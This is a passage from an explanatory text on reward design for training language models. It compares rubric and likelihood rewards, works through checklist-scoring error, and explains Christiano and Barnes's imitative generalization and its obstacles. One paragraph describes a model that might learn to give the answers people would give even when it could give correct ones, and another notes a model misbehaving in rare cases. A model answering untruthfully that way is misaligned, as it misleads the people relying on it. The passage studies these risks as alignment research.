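Rubrics also differ from likelihood rewards in how they treat answers that are better than the reference. Suppose the policy's answer includes all three recommendations and adds that the patient's medication may be causing the problem. The rubric gives it full marks, the same as an answer with only the three recommendations, so the policy has no incentive to look for the medication problem but isn't penalized for finding it. In the simple model of quality used earlier, when two answers are both better than the reference, a likelihood reward usually ranks the worse one higher,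 while a rubric would score them equally.

That holds only if the criteria describe what an answer should achieve. If a model turns a three-page algebraic proof into criteria such as "expands both sides correctly", a two-line symmetry argument fails them. The trainer depends on both the model that writes the rubric and the judge that applies it, and the padding problem that Mahmoud and colleagues found can return.

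#### Many small verdicts or one large one

Dash and colleagues worked out when a checklist gives a better training signal than a single overall verdict. Their checklists came from prompts, but the argument also applies to criteria drawn from references. If a judge's errors on $K$ criteria are independent, averaging the verdicts leaves a variance of at most $1/(4K)$. However, averaging also gives partial credit, so an answer that fails overall can still earn most of the reward.

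Suppose a judge giving one overall verdict wrongly accepts 20% of bad answers. Bad answers should get a reward of 0, so the mean squared error on them is 0.20. Now suppose the judge instead checks ten criteria, is right about each one 95% of the time, and the reward is the fraction it marks as met. A bad answer that meets four criteria gets an average reward of 0.41, with a mean squared error of 0.17, slightly better than the single verdict. For a bad answer that meets nine, the error is 0.74, which is far worse.

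Whether that matters depends on the task. A contract that lacks one essential clause may be useless, so nine-tenths of the reward is much too high. A health answer that omits one minor recommendation is still good, so partial credit is appropriate. Errors on different criteria are also likely to be correlated, which reduces the benefit of averaging.

In one set of experiments, training on checklist scores from a model judge raised IFEval accuracy by up to 11.1 points. A program graded the IFEval results, so the gain can't come from fooling the judge. But the method may not work as well for writing a novel's next chapter, which is harder to divide into criteria than instructions such as "use exactly three bullet points".

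Rubrics may work best when added to other rewards. Xu and colleagues, for example, got better results when they added rubric checks to their likelihood reward. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone. It also mentions rubrics that penalize spurious steps in mathematical reasoning, which neither a verifier of final answers nor a likelihood reward would penalize.

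### Notes that help people answer harder questions

All of these methods take the references as given. *Imitative generalization* is meant to help people write better ones. Paul Christiano proposed it, and *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Beth Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version. This version assumes a large set $D$ of questions with known answers and a second set $D'$ of unfamiliar questions that people can't yet answer well. The aim is to find written notes, $z$, that contain what a machine could learn from $D$ in a form people can use on $D'$.

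1. People rate how plausible various candidate notes are. They also rate how likely the known answer to a question would be if the notes were true. Models learn to imitate both kinds of rating, because there are far too many candidates for people to rate them all.
2. A program searches for the notes that score best on the two ratings combined:

$$z^\star=\arg\max_z\left[\log P_H(z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P_H(y\mid x,z)\right]$$

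3. People read $z^\star$ and use it to answer a random sample of the questions in $D'$.
4. A model learns to imitate those answers and then handles the rest of $D'$.

Here $P_H$ is a person's judgment of probability. The sum is very close to a log-probability reward. Each known answer $y$ is a reference, the notes take the place of the trace, and a person (or a model imitating one) is the scorer. Unlike a trace, the notes have to work for every question, and people also judge whether they are believable.

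Barnes illustrates this with photographs of dogs. In the labelled photos, every husky stands on snow, while some of the unlabelled huskies stand on grass. A neural network might learn that a white lower half means "husky", which works perfectly on the labelled photos. People would find that rule much less plausible than "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf". If both rules fit the labelled photos equally well, the second is chosen for its higher plausibility rating, and people who read it can recognize a husky on grass.

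However, plausibility can only decide between explanations that predict the labels about equally well. Suppose people consider the wolf description 1,000 times as plausible as the snow rule, an advantage of 6.9 nats. If the snow rule gives each correct label a probability of 0.97 and the description gives it 0.90, the snow rule gains 0.075 nats per photo. After 100 photos it has gained 7.5 nats, which outweighs the description's advantage. People would therefore have to judge fairly accurately how implausible a bad explanation is, not just notice that it is.

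#### Why it was meant to go beyond demonstrations

The usual alternative is to train a model on questions people can answer and hope that it also answers harder ones truthfully. Barnes points out that such a model might instead learn to give the answers people would give, even when those are wrong and it could give correct ones. Both behaviors fit the training data equally well, because people's answers were right on every question in it.

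Imitative generalization doesn't rely on the model to carry its honesty over to harder questions. People answer a sample of those questions themselves, and the model only imitates them on more questions of the same kind. Their answers can be better than any demonstration they could have given before, because the notes summarize far more data than a person could read. The final model still has a ceiling, but it is the level of people who have the notes. (Even then, imitation only ensures good answers on average. A model could still behave badly in cases too rare to appear in the sample.)

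#### What stands in the way

Barnes calls the idea "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". The main difficulty is the form of the notes. Ordinary text may be too long or too clumsy. A description of everything a vision model knows about images would be enormous, and it isn't clear how written instructions could help a person predict how a protein folds. Searching over long texts is also hard, because text has no gradient to follow.

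The notes could instead include a neural network with labels explaining what its parts detect. A person could then rely on a part that recognizes floppy ears without knowing how it works. But someone has to check that the labels are true. A snow detector labelled "husky detector" would fit the training photos as well as a real one, and people would have to notice that it responds even when there are no signs of ears, fur or a tail.

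A critical review, *notes on learning the prior*, argues that judging the notes may be much harder than using them. A person answering one question needs to read only the relevant passages, but someone rating the plausibility of the notes has to assess all of them, including how distant parts fit together. AI assistants could help by summarizing the notes or debating what they imply, but the method would then depend on those assistants being trustworthy. The review also discusses Geoffrey Irving's suspicion that notes good enough to compete with an ordinary neural network would end up being that network's weights, in which case finding readable notes would be much the same problem as interpreting the network.

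Accurate notes might still not help people if the notes rely on unfamiliar concepts. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, calls the task of matching a model's concepts to human ones *ontology identification* and considers it the most obvious core difficulty for this approach. For example, a model might predict social trends using principles that never mention what any individual wants. People who had those principles could perhaps reproduce the model's predictions but still not know whether a plan based on them was dangerous.

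A modest version would be fairly easy to test. A program could search for a few pages of notes that make a frozen model give higher probability to experts' answers across a whole dataset, and people could reject any notes they found implausible. Novices would then answer new questions with or without the notes. If the notes made the experts' answers more probable but didn't help the novices, the search would have found hints that only the model could use.
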